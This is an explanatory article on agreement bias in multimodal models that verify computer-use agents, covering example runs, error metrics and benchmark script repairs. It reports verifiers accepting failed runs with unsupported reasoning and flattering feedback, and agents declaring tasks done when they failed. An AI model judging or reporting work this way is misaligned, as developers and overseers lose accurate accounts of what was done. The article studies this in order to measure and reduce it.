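# Agreement bias in multimodal models that verify computer-use agents, and self-grounded verification

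## What does a model-based verifier of computer use do?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a graphical interface, such as a web browser or a desktop, by clicking, typing and scrolling to complete a task described in ordinary language. Developers increasingly use a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text, to decide whether the agent did the task. This model is called a verifier, though many papers call it a judge. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on thousands of recorded attempts and found a strong tendency to accept flawed behaviour as correct, which they named agreement bias. As a remedy, they proposed self-grounded verification, in which the model first describes how the task is normally done and then judges the attempt.

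### A run and its verdict

Take a made-up example. A user asks an agent to put the cheapest blue kettle from an online shop into the basket, and the agent does the following:

1. On the home page, it types "blue kettle" into the search bar and presses Enter.
2. On the results page, it clicks the first kettle, which costs 34 dollars.
3. On the product page, it clicks "Add to basket".
4. On the basket page, which now lists one blue kettle, it declares the task done.

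The agent failed because the third kettle on the results page cost 22 dollars, but nothing in the last screenshot shows the failure. The sequence of screenshots and actions that records such an attempt is called a trajectory, or a run for short. In *OSReward*, a benchmark for testing verifiers, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also record the agent's written reasoning at each step. They use the term "false success" for a run like this one, where the agent declares the task done but has failed.

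The verifier receives the instruction, the list of actions, some or all of the screenshots, and a prompt that may contain a rubric (a list of requirements to check the run against). It returns a verdict. Andrade and colleagues define the verifier as a function r : T × Q → ℝ × (V ∪ {∅}), where T is the set of trajectories and Q is the set of tasks. The function returns a numerical score in ℝ and, optionally, further output in V, such as written feedback. In practice the score is often 0 or 1, and a few lines of code extract it from the model's text. For the kettle run, a good verifier would return 0, perhaps with the comment that a cheaper blue kettle was on the results page.

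The verifier can return that comment only if its designer gives it the necessary input. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave its verifier the instruction, the actions and, in most experiments, only the last screenshot, because earlier screenshots did not seem to help the models of the time. With that input, a verifier could notice that the agent never sorted by price but could not see the 22-dollar kettle. Other designs replace screenshots with text. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes one verifier that reads model-written summaries of what changed from page to page and gives a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

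A verifier can judge each step as well as the whole run. Pan and colleagues write the verdict as a series of numbers, one for each step. To judge the whole run, they set every number to zero except the last, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. To judge single steps, they give 1 to an action that completes the task, zero or more to an action that makes progress, and a negative value to an action that contributes nothing. In the kettle run, the search makes progress, but the click on the 34-dollar kettle does not. Judging each step takes more compute, because the model runs once per step instead of once per attempt.

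A common compromise is for the verifier to read the run so far every few steps, while the agent can still change course. If the agent has just opened the wrong product page, a check at that point could send it back to the results, whereas a verdict on the finished run would come too late to correct the mistake. Researchers also divide runs by content. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, split more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had model judges decide which of them each agent had met, which shows where in a task an agent went wrong.

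### Why not write a script?

The older way to check a run is with an oracle script. A person writes this script for a particular task, and it has privileged access to the environment. Research on agreement bias repeatedly uses two benchmarks that supply such scripts. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a classified-ads marketplace, and many of its instructions combine text with a picture ("Buy this product", next to a photo). OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real desktop with ordinary applications, and some tasks span several applications.

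One OSWorld task, which Steel.dev quotes on its leaderboard of agents, is to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting in Chrome. A script can check the result by inspecting the state of the computer after the agent has stopped, which is a large advantage over a model that has to infer the state from screenshots. But somebody has to work out, for every task, which file, setting or page element would prove success. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site, each of the 369 tasks has its own starting configuration and evaluation script, and the scripts together use 134 different evaluation functions. The scripts also need upkeep. For OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of July 2025, XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and fragile checks.

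The need for access is probably the harder limit. Sun and colleagues point out that a researcher working from saved runs has no live machine to inspect. Many tasks in real use also have no outcome that a script could check. Andrade and colleagues give the example of an agent that must add the least expensive opaque phone case to a cart, where someone must first decide how opaque the case has to be. Oracles also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong.

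People can judge what scripts cannot, but they are slow. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each run independently and sent disagreements to two senior reviewers. Labelling 1,019 runs this way took roughly 800 hours of work, or about three quarters of an hour per run. Training and evaluating agents can require millions of verdicts, so the field turned to model-based verifiers more because human labelling is too slow at that scale than because models had been shown to judge well.

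### What developers do with the verdicts

The simplest use of a verifier is to score an agent. A developer runs the agent on a set of tasks, the verifier accepts or rejects each run, and the share of accepted runs is the agent's success rate. If the verifier accepts the kettle run, that rate will be slightly too high.

Developers also use verifiers to filter training data. They let an agent attempt many tasks, keep the runs that the verifier accepts, and train a model to imitate them. Pan and colleagues did this for iPhone tasks, where no benchmark or training data existed, and raised their agent's success rate by around 75% in relative terms. The risk is that if the verifier accepts the kettle run in the example, the next model will learn to click the first search result.

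In reinforcement learning, the verdict serves as the reward. The agent tries tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Lù and colleagues argue that false acceptances should be kept low here because they add noise to the training signal. This may understate the problem, because random errors partly cancel out over many runs, whereas a verifier that reliably accepts buying the first search result rewards the agent for a bad habit.

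Finally, a verifier can correct an agent while it works. It reads the run so far and writes feedback, which goes into the agent's context before its next action. A related method, Reflexion, applies the correction between attempts. After the verifier rejects a run, the agent writes down what went wrong and tries again with those notes. Both methods depend on the verifier noticing the failure. If it approves the 34-dollar kettle, the feedback won't prompt the agent to go back, and Reflexion won't start a second attempt.

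### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose the shopping agent attempts ten tasks, succeeds on four and fails on six, and a verifier then judges all ten runs.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successful runs | 4 | 0 | 4/4 = 100% |
| 6 failed runs | 3 | 3 | 3/6 = 50% |

The verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful runs that it accepts, here 100%. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of failed runs that it rejects, here 50%. Sun and colleagues call these rates success recall and fail recall. The three failed runs that the verifier accepted are false positives, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the TNR, also 50%.

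This verifier judges seven of ten runs correctly. Its three errors are all failed runs that it accepts as successes, so it counts seven successes when there were four. If a developer trained on the accepted runs, three in every seven examples would be failures.

### The first verifiers and their agents

Model-based verification of computer use goes back to early 2024. WebVoyager, a web-agent project from that year, used GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images, in place of human graders. Pan and colleagues, working at the same time, studied the verifier itself and built two versions. In one, GPT-4V received the screenshot directly, reasoned in writing and then returned a verdict. In the other, a smaller model described the screenshots in words, and a text-only model judged the run from the descriptions. They hid the user's instruction from the describing model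 because, when it could see the instruction, it tended to report things that the task needed but that were not on the screen. This was an early hint that knowing the desired outcome can distort what a model reports.

On WebArena, a text-based predecessor of VisualWebArena with 812 tasks, the GPT-4V verifier agreed with the oracle on 80.6% of runs, and the best two-model version on 82.1%. On 120 Android tasks, with human judgments as the reference, GPT-4V reached 90.6%. These figures helped to establish the method, but overall agreement is a weak measure of a verifier when nearly all the runs have the same outcome. The WebArena agent, built on GPT-4, succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so a rule that rejected every run unseen would have agreed with the oracle about 85% of the time, more often than either verifier. The verifiers were still useful for picking out good runs, which such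 a rule could not do. When GPT-4V's verdicts drove Reflexion, the agent's success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms.

Agents have since improved. In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed 72.36%. In the 2025 experiments of Andrade and colleagues, agents succeeded on 22% to 47% of their tasks. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system from the company Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%. The Intelligence Indeed system can also write code to carry out its tasks.

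For a given error rate, the share of failures among the runs a verifier accepts depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a verifier with the rates in the table above, a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 50%, judges 100 runs. If the agent succeeds on 22 of them, the verifier accepts those 22 and 39 failures, so nearly two thirds of the accepted runs are failures. If the agent succeeds on 86, only 7 of the 93 accepted runs are failures. The accepted runs make a much cleaner training set in the second case, but the verifier still misses half of the failures.

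Failures are still common on harder work. OSWorld 2.0, the successor benchmark, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks average about 27 weighted checkpoints, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task in full. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but completed only 41.7% of tasks in full, according to Anthropic figures from September 2026 relayed by Zeeb (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*. Many runs must therefore get most of the way and still fail, and a long run with one missing piece is probably harder for a verifier to reject than a kettle at the wrong price.

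## What is agreement bias, and what is it not?

### The deodorant run

Andrade and colleagues illustrate agreement bias with a recorded run from VisualWebArena, similar to the kettle example. The task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in the shop's "Deodorants & Antiperspirants" category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent typed "deodorant killer" into the search box, clicked once to put the first result in the cart, and stopped with a message that the deodorant was now in the cart. You can tell from these actions alone that the agent made two mistakes. It never compared prices, and it never went to the checkout, so it bought nothing.

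The verifier returned "SUCCESS". Its written reasoning made four claims, and the run supports none of them:

- The deodorant was the cheapest match. The agent had not sorted the results by price or looked at a second product.
- It belonged to the right category. The agent had used the general search box and never opened the category.
- It had "killer" on the packaging. The agent did nothing to check this, and the product's nineteen-word title does not contain the word.
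- The agent had completed every necessary step. The task was to buy the deodorant, and the agent stopped at the cart.

Some of these claims may be true. For example, the word "killer" could be on the packaging in the product photo. But the verifier gave no evidence for them, and the first three repeat the user's instruction almost word for word as findings. To prevent this kind of error, Pan and colleagues had hidden the instruction from the model that described their screenshots.

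The prompt did not encourage the verifier to be lenient. It told the model not to assume that the agent's work was right or wrong, and it offered "partial success" as a middle label, which counts as 0, the same as "failure". A second verifier also accepted the run, even though it used Pan and colleagues' rubric, which warns that a task has probably failed if the agent had to rank items and skipped the sorting step.

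### Two definitions

In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Andrade and colleagues defined agreement bias as "a strong tendency for MLLMs to favor information in their context window". MLLMs are multimodal large language models, and the context window is everything the model receives with a request. By December 2025, they had changed the definition to "a strong tendency for MLLMs to over-validate agent behavior". A NeurIPS 2025 listing of the paper still has the older wording, while the ICLR 2026 abstract has the newer one.

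The July wording is a rather loose claim about the cause. The verifier's context window holds the agent's actions, the word "cheapest", the page of search results and, for the second verifier, the warning about sorting. A preference for information in the window does not predict which of these the verifier will follow when they conflict. To test the claim, a researcher would have to change the window's contents and see whether the verdicts change too, for example by adding a false note that a successful run had failed. If the model favours whatever it is given, it should then reject good runs as readily as it now accepts bad ones.

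A researcher can measure over-validation without such an experiment by comparing the verifier's verdicts with the known outcomes of a set of runs. In practice, a verifier over-validates if its false positive rate is high and well above the share of successful runs it rejects. That finding would hold even if every proposed explanation of it were wrong.

The experiments measured over-validation from the start. Even in July, the formal part of the paper described models that "tend to judge flawed trajectories as aligned with the task", so the later change to the headline definition mostly makes it match the data. The older sense, which concerns context, partly survives in the December version, where Andrade and colleagues still speak of agreement bias when a model's general description of a task drifts towards the particular run it has been shown. Neither version sets a threshold for "strong".

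### A leaning, as opposed to plain inaccuracy

The deodorant verdict alone doesn't show agreement bias, because any imperfect verifier will sometimes accept a failed run. A verifier that decided by coin toss would accept about half of failed runs, but it would also reject about half of successful ones. A verifier has agreement bias when its errors are mostly accepted failures rather than rejected successes, and detecting this requires many failed and successful runs.

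*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to separate accuracy from leniency in text-only judges that mark answers to trivia questions. A judge reaches the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with probability P_+, which the paper calls leniency bias. A judge with no leaning has a P_+ of 0.5. The judge therefore accepts a share (1 − P_c) × P_+ of the wrong answers and rejects a share (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+) of the right ones.

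Two of their small judges, Mistral 7B and JudgeLM 7B, were about equally accurate, with a P_c of 0.70 and 0.68, but P_+ was 0.87 for Mistral and 0.19 for JudgeLM. According to the formulas, Mistral accepts about 26% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of right ones, while JudgeLM accepts 6% of wrong answers and rejects 26% of right ones. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, both would err about 15% or 16% of the time, Mistral mostly by accepting wrong answers and JudgeLM mostly by rejecting right ones.

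In computer use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in most of the detailed tests by Andrade and colleagues, accepted 90% of successful VisualWebArena runs and 53% of failed ones. The same arithmetic gives a P_c of 0.37 and a P_+ of 0.84. The low P_c means that the verifier was often unreliable, and the high P_+ means that it was much more likely to accept a failed run than to reject a successful one. A verifier could improve on either measure without improving on the other.

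It can be hard to tell from a single run whether the verifier misperceived the image or was swayed by the agent's answer. In another VisualWebArena task, the agent had to count the buns in a picture and post the number as a comment. It miscounted, and the verifier praised it for counting accurately. Andrade and colleagues attribute this to current multimodal models being poor at counting. One could check by asking the verifier to count the buns without showing it the agent's answer. If it gives the same wrong number, the problem is its perception. If it gets the number right, seeing the agent's answer had swayed it.

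### Does the verifier just take the agent's word for it?

In these experiments, the verifier received screenshots and the agent's actions as the browser or desktop had executed them. Labels or markers on the screenshots showed what the agent could click or where it had clicked. The verifier did not receive the reasoning that the agent wrote before each action, so it was mostly not repeating the agent's opinion of its own work, although the word "agreement" suggests that.

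The exception is the agent's closing message, which the verifier sees. An agent on VisualWebArena ends a run with a stop action that can contain text, and the OSWorld agent's equivalent can include a reason why the task is complete. In the deodorant run, the agent claimed only that the item was in the cart, which was true, but agents claim more in other closing messages.

Two further runs suggest that the agent's message is not the main influence. In one, the agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket, took the first search result, and announced that the least expensive red blanket was in the cart. The verifier with the rubric called this statement misleading because the agent had not compared prices, but still marked the run as a success. In the other run, the agent bought a canvas print with grapes on it and stopped with an empty message. The verifier had no statement to copy, yet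 it asserted that the agent had correctly identified the least expensive print. The benchmark's own script also accepted that run, so it is not a false positive, but the verifier's reasoning was no better founded than in the deodorant case.

So agreement here means accepting the behaviour shown as adequate to the task. But these are only two runs, and the closing message may well contribute to agreement in others. Deleting it from a large set of failed runs and judging them again would show how much the acceptance rate falls.

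### Self-preference

Language models tend to rate text they wrote themselves more highly than other text. If this preference caused agreement bias, a verifier should be more lenient with an agent built on the same model than with agents built on other models. Andrade and colleagues tested several pairings of verifier and agent on VisualWebArena. The table gives the share of failed runs that each verifier accepted.

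| Verifier | Gemini 2.5 agent (47% success rate) | Gemini 2.0 agent (33% success rate) | GPT-4o agent (31% success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 72% | not reported | 58% |

The top row shows that Gemini 2.5 was most lenient with its own agent. This is more likely due to the agent's strength than to self-preference, since it was the strongest of the three and its failures were harder to spot. Gemini 2.0 was also more lenient with that agent than with the GPT-4o one, by 14 percentage points, compared with 16 for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 accepted the same share of failed runs, 37%, from Gemini 2.0 as from GPT-4o, so it did not favour its own model family. Self-preference also cannot explain why it accepted that many failed runs from another company's model.

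A verifier might also accept failed runs because it treats the agent's actions as its own, whoever produced them. The standard prompt laid out each run as a conversation, with the screenshots as user messages and the agent's actions in the slots that normally hold the model's own earlier replies. Presenting the same actions as quoted material inside the user's message would test this explanation. The prompt from Pan and colleagues does so, and Gemini 2.5 still accepted 47% of failed runs with it, compared with 53% with the standard prompt. The comparison is rough because the Pan prompt also adds a rubric and shows only the last screenshot, but the layout does not look like the main cause.

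### Sycophancy

Agreement bias differs from sycophancy, which means telling people what they seem to want to hear. To test for sycophancy, we could have the verifier judge the same runs twice, once with a note that the user is sure the agent succeeded and once with a note that the user is sure it failed. A sycophantic verifier's verdicts would follow the user's opinion, so the second note would make it too strict. Agreement bias appeared in these experiments even though the verifier's prompt expressed no view about whether the run had gone well.

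Politeness towards the agent could still have influenced the verifier. The prompt asked for feedback to help the agent progress, and the verifier often wrote it in the tone of an encouraging teacher. In one run, the agent had to give the location from a classified ad, and it answered without opening the ad. The answer matched the benchmark's, but nothing in the run supported it, and the feedback began "Great job!" Judging the runs again without asking for feedback would show whether politeness plays a part. Sycophancy and agreement bias may also share a cause, since Andrade and colleagues suspect that training models on human approval contributes to over-validation.

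### Sensitivity to wording and order

Model judges can change their verdicts when someone rephrases the question or reorders the options. A judge that favours the first option on a list will be too lenient when "success" comes first and too strict when "failure" does. Reversing the list should therefore reverse the error, whereas agreement bias should make the judge too lenient in either order.

Agreement bias persisted when the prompt was reworded. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 ways of asking for the verdict, including reversed criteria, rephrased labels and numerical scales from 1 to 10. Averaged over all of them, the verifier called 70% of runs successful, while the oracle accepted 57%. The wording did affect how lenient the verifier was, so agreement bias and sensitivity to wording can occur together, but the scores bunched at the favourable end almost regardless of the wording.

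Tests of order sensitivity also measure something other than agreement bias. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges the same reference answers in three different orders and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. The larger models were consistent, and most of the smaller ones were less so. The test measures consistency, not whether the verdicts are right, so a verifier that accepted every run would get a perfect score.

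Steady verdicts can even be a bad sign, if the judge is ignoring part of its input. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of more than 1,800 examples for multimodal judges, makes controlled changes to the question, the image or the response and measures how the judgments change. Across 26 models, it found systematic neglect of some kinds of input. The deodorant run could be tested in a similar way, by editing the page of search results so that a cheaper deodorant, with "killer" in large letters on the packaging, sits next to the one the agent chose. If the verifier still called the agent's choice the cheapest, it probably was not using the prices in the screenshot.

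## How is agreement bias measured?

Andrade and colleagues measure agreement bias by comparing the model's verdicts with those of the benchmarks' oracle scripts, after repairing faulty scripts in VisualWebArena. The formulas below treat the scripts' verdicts as correct, although these are sometimes wrong.

### A hundred runs

On VisualWebArena, the Gemini 2.5 Flash verifier had a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.47, and the agent succeeded on 47% of its tasks. (The repeated 47 is a coincidence.) In 100 such runs, the verdicts would be roughly as follows.

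| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 47 successful runs | 42 | 5 |
| 53 failed runs | 28 | 25 |

The verifier accepts about 70 runs, so a developer who relied on it would report a success rate of 70% instead of 47%. Of those runs, 28 are failures, so the verifier's precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, is about 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the reference, is 67%.

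The bias score is the mean, over all runs, of the verdict minus the reference. With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, the difference is +1 for an accepted failure, −1 for a rejected success and 0 for a correct verdict. Here 28 runs score +1 and 5 score −1, so the bias is about +0.23, or 23 percentage points. This equals the reported success rate minus the true one. The formula in the paper uses the expected difference for each run, because a model can return different verdicts on the same run when its output is sampled at random.

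These figures differ by a few points from the paper's table, which lists an accuracy of 65% and a bias of 26 points. Rounding in the published rates accounts for at most about one point of the difference. A success rate of 43% would reproduce both of the table's figures, so the runs behind that row may have succeeded slightly less often than the stated 47%.

### The effect of the agent's success rate

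TPR depends only on the successful runs and TNR only on the failed ones, so neither changes just because the mix of runs changes, but the other measures do. The table shows how the same verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.47, would score with three agents that have different true success rates, s. The success rates are those of the OSWorld agent in the 2025 experiments, the VisualWebArena agent, and Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified.

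| Measure | Formula | s = 0.22 | s = 0.47 | s = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | s·TPR + (1 − s)(1 − TNR) | 61% | 70% | 85% |
| Bias | (1 − s)(1 − TNR) − s(1 − TPR) | +39 points | +23 points | −1 point |
| Accuracy | s·TPR + (1 − s)·TNR | 56% | 67% | 84% |
| Precision | s·TPR / reported success rate | 32% | 60% | 91% |

In the last column, the bias is close to zero only because failures are rare. Out of 100 runs, the verifier accepts about 7 failures and rejects about 9 successes, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A bias score near zero is therefore poor evidence that a verifier is even-handed, unless the agent also fails fairly often.

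Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the success rate at which the sign changes:

s = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

For this verifier it is 0.53/0.63, or about 84%. The verifier overstates the success rate of any agent below that level and understates the rate of any agent above it. The table simplifies by holding the two rates fixed. A stronger agent's failures are often harder to spot, so the verifier's TNR would probably drop.

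AgentRewardBench ranks verifiers by precision, which helps a developer estimate how clean a filtered training set will be. But a verifier's precision depends on the mix of runs it is tested on. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports how much precision varied between samples in its audit of an automatic scorer that flags chatbots' unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, the scorer's precision was 67% on a sample weighted towards difficult cases and 96% on a balanced one. The samples were small, so part of that gap may be chance, but a change in the mix alone would be enough to change precision.

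### Distance skewness

Andrade and colleagues also report distance skewness (dSkew), which measures how asymmetric the errors are around zero. They took both dSkew and the bias score from *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models overrate their own work. In one of its examples, GPT-4 revised its translation of a Yoruba sentence twice. On a scale where 0 is perfect, a human rater scored the result −11 and GPT-4 scored it 0, a difference of +11.

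To compute dSkew, take every pair of runs, including each run paired with itself, and call their differences d and d′. Then

dSkew = 1 − (mean size of d − d′) / (mean size of d + d′)

If the errors are symmetric around zero, changing the sign of d′ makes no difference on average, so the two means are equal and dSkew is 0.

The formula is much simpler when verdicts are 0 or 1. Let p be the share of all runs that are accepted failures, q the share that are rejected successes, and z the share with correct verdicts, so that p + q + z = 1. A random pair of runs falls into one of five groups.

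| Pair | Probability | Size of d − d′ | Size of d + d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted failures | p² | 0 | 2 |
| Two rejected successes | q² | 0 | 2 |
| One accepted failure, one rejected success | 2pq | 2 | 0 |
| One error, one correct verdict | 2z(p + q) | 1 | 1 |
| Two correct verdicts | z² | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each size by its probability and adding gives a mean of 4pq + 2z(p + q) for d − d′, and a mean of 2p² + 2q² + 2z(p + q) for d + d′. Substituting these and cancelling the 2s gives

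dSkew = (p − q)² / (p² + q² + z(p + q))

In the 100-run example, p is 0.281, q is 0.047 and z is 0.672, so dSkew is 0.055/0.302, or about 0.18. The figure in the paper's table is 21, out of a maximum of 100. A success rate of 43% would also reproduce the 21.

The result agrees with the standard definition, which Xu and colleagues give in a general form that measures asymmetry around any chosen centre and reduces to the version used here when the centre is zero. They state that dSkew always lies between 0 and 1, is 0 only for a symmetric distribution, and is 1 only when every difference is the same and lies on one side of the centre. Similarly, the simplified formula gives 0 when p equals q and 1 when every run is an accepted failure. (If the verifier makes no errors, the fraction is 0/0, and dSkew is 0 by convention.) When q is zero, dSkew and the bias both equal p. The published OSWorld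 results are consistent with this, since the bias and skewness figures are identical for each of the four verifiers with a TPR of 100%.

The numerator is the square of the bias, p − q, so dSkew is never negative and can't show whether a verifier is too lenient or too strict. If the verifier in the example had wrongly rejected 28 runs and wrongly accepted 5, its bias would be −23 points, but its dSkew would still be 0.18. Andrade and colleagues write that positive values of both measures mean verdicts more favourable than the human ones, but this is true only of bias. The mistake does not undermine their conclusion, because every bias score in their main tables is positive. In the translation experiments by Xu and colleagues, Gemini's dSkew fell and then rose as its bias moved from one side of zero to the other, because dSkew reflects the size of the bias but not its direction.

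dSkew adds little when verdicts are 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues needed it because their translation scores ran from −25 to 0, so many small overestimates could cancel a few large underestimates, giving zero bias even though the distribution was lopsided. With 0 or 1 verdicts, zero bias means that accepted failures and rejected successes are equally common, so the distribution is already symmetric. The size of dSkew is also hard to interpret. A verifier whose only error in 100 runs is accepting a failure has a dSkew of just 0.01, although all of its error is in one direction.

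### Accuracy when most runs fail

The 2024 WebArena verifiers agreed with the oracle less often than a rule that rejects every run would have, and the same happened on OSWorld in 2025. For an agent that succeeded on 22% of its tasks, the rule would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for the Gemini 2.5 Flash verifier.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving successes and failures equal weight, however many there are of each:

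balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

The OSWorld verifier had a TPR of 97% and a TNR of 63%, so its balanced accuracy was 80%. The rule that rejects everything has a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with the hard subset of their benchmark, where 70% of the runs are failures. Their best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reached an accuracy of 69.7%, about what a judge would get by always answering "fail". Its balanced accuracy was also 69.7%, compared with 50% for always answering "fail".

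There is a further argument for balanced accuracy when the purpose is to compare agents. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that a judge shrinks the true gap between two agents by a factor called Youden's J:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

The verifier in the 100-run example has a J of 0.37. If one agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and another on 50%, the verifier marks about 68% and 72% as successes, which shrinks the true gap of 10 points to less than 4. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges by how much of the true gap they preserve. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each time trying to pick the one that would best rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

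However, balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a verifier is lenient or strict. The verifier in the example scores 68.5%, but so would one with the two rates swapped, so readers still need TPR and TNR separately. Weighting the two rates equally may also be wrong for a given use. A developer with plenty of runs might be willing to discard half of the successes to get a cleaner training set.

### Recovering the true success rate

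If the two rates are known, a developer can work backwards from the reported success rate to the true one. Let a be the share of runs that the verifier accepts. The formula for the reported success rate rearranges to

a = (TPR + TNR − 1)·s + (1 − TNR)

and solving for s gives

s = (a + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. In the example, a is 0.704, so s is (0.704 + 0.47 − 1)/0.37, which is 0.47. This only recovers the success rate the example started with, but the formula is useful for new runs without labels. If the developer improves the agent and the verifier now accepts 75% of its runs, the corrected success rate is 0.22/0.37, or about 59%. The reported rate rose by less than 5 points, while the corrected rate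 rose by about 12.

All of this depends on measuring the rates on labelled runs similar to the ones being scored. The labelled set can contain a different proportion of successes, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage over several rival methods. But the verifier must accept the same share of successes in both sets, and the same share of failures. They warn that this can fail to hold if, for example, response length or style affects the judge differently in the two sets.

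That condition is hard to meet for computer use. Correcting the VisualWebArena figure with the same model's OSWorld rates would give 0.334/0.60, or about 56% instead of 47%. Changing only the agent may be enough to make the correction inaccurate, since Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias more severe on runs from stronger agents. In a severe case, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the same judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions from a standard test and 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler used one shared set of rates to compare two models on these questions, the corrected comparison could favor the wrong model with high confidence.

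Even with suitable runs, the correction needs a lot of labels, because any error in the inputs is divided by J. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, for n scored runs, m₀ labelled failures and m₁ labelled successes:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − s)²·TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + s²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

If the developer scores all 910 VisualWebArena tasks and has labels for 50 failures and 50 successes, the 95% interval around the corrected 47% is about 24 points either way, as large as the bias the correction was meant to remove. With 500 labels of each kind, it is still about 11 points either way. Crayton had the same problem when correcting a difference between two prompts using rates from 48 labelled responses per prompt. The correction reduced a measured difference of +11 points to +3, with an interval from −15 to +20.

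The developer would do better to have people label 100 runs chosen at random and count the successes, which gives an interval of about 10 points either way. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the verifier's TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can beat a plain count from the same number of human labels, even with unlimited runs for the verifier to score. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, was accurate enough.

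*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and compares it with estimators that make better use of the labels and have lower variance. One of these, PPI++, starts from the success rate among the labelled runs and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the verifier accepts unlabelled runs than labelled ones. Fiedler found that PPI++ performed better than the correction when J was low. But it requires the labelled runs to have the same success rate as the rest, so the developer has to draw them at random from the runs being scored and label a new sample for each agent.

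## When a verifier and a benchmark disagree, which is right?

A verifier's measured false positive rate depends on the reference labels as well as on the verifier. In the 100-run example, the oracle script marked 53 runs as failures, and the verifier accepted 28 of them, or 53%. If the agent had actually done the task in 5 of those 28 runs, but in a way the script didn't recognise, the verifier was right to accept those 5. That leaves 48 real failures, of which the verifier accepted 23, so its false positive rate is 48%.

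A script can also be too permissive. Suppose instead that 5 of the runs that both the script and the verifier accepted were really failures. The script counts those five mistakes as correct verdicts, and the verifier's true false positive rate is 33 out of 58, or 57%. So a script that rejects good runs makes a verifier look more lenient than it is, and a script that accepts bad runs makes it look less lenient.

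### Repairing VisualWebArena's scripts

Andrade and colleagues found several kinds of fault in VisualWebArena's scripts and fixed those that didn't require subjective judgment. Some scripts enforced a requirement that the instruction never mentioned. For tasks of the form "Find me the <item> with <attributes>", the agent had to finish on the item's own page, so an agent that found the right item in a list and stopped there would fail. The researchers added a sentence to the instruction telling the agent to open the page.

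Another kind of fault let failed runs pass. In some tasks, the agent must subscribe to every forum whose name starts with a given letter and that has a picture of a given object in its top posts. In some versions no forum qualifies, so the agent should check the candidates and subscribe to none. The original script checked only that there were no new subscriptions, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. The repaired script also checks that the agent visited pages of candidate forums.

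To test the repairs, Andrade and colleagues compared the old and new scripts with human labels from AgentRewardBench. This dataset contains 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks by agents built on four models, and experts labeled whether each run succeeded. The table shows how well the scripts matched the human labels on VisualWebArena runs.

| Measure | Original scripts | Repaired scripts |
|---|---|---|
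| TPR | 58% | 92% |
| TNR | 96% | 100% |
| Precision | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 98% |

The original scripts rejected 42% of the runs people had judged successful but accepted only 4% of the failed ones. They were much too strict, which would have made any verifier look lenient. The four measures together imply that about 29% of these runs were successes. At that rate, about 15% of the runs the original scripts failed were really successes, so even a perfect verifier would have appeared to accept that share of failures. With the repaired scripts, that share is about 3%.

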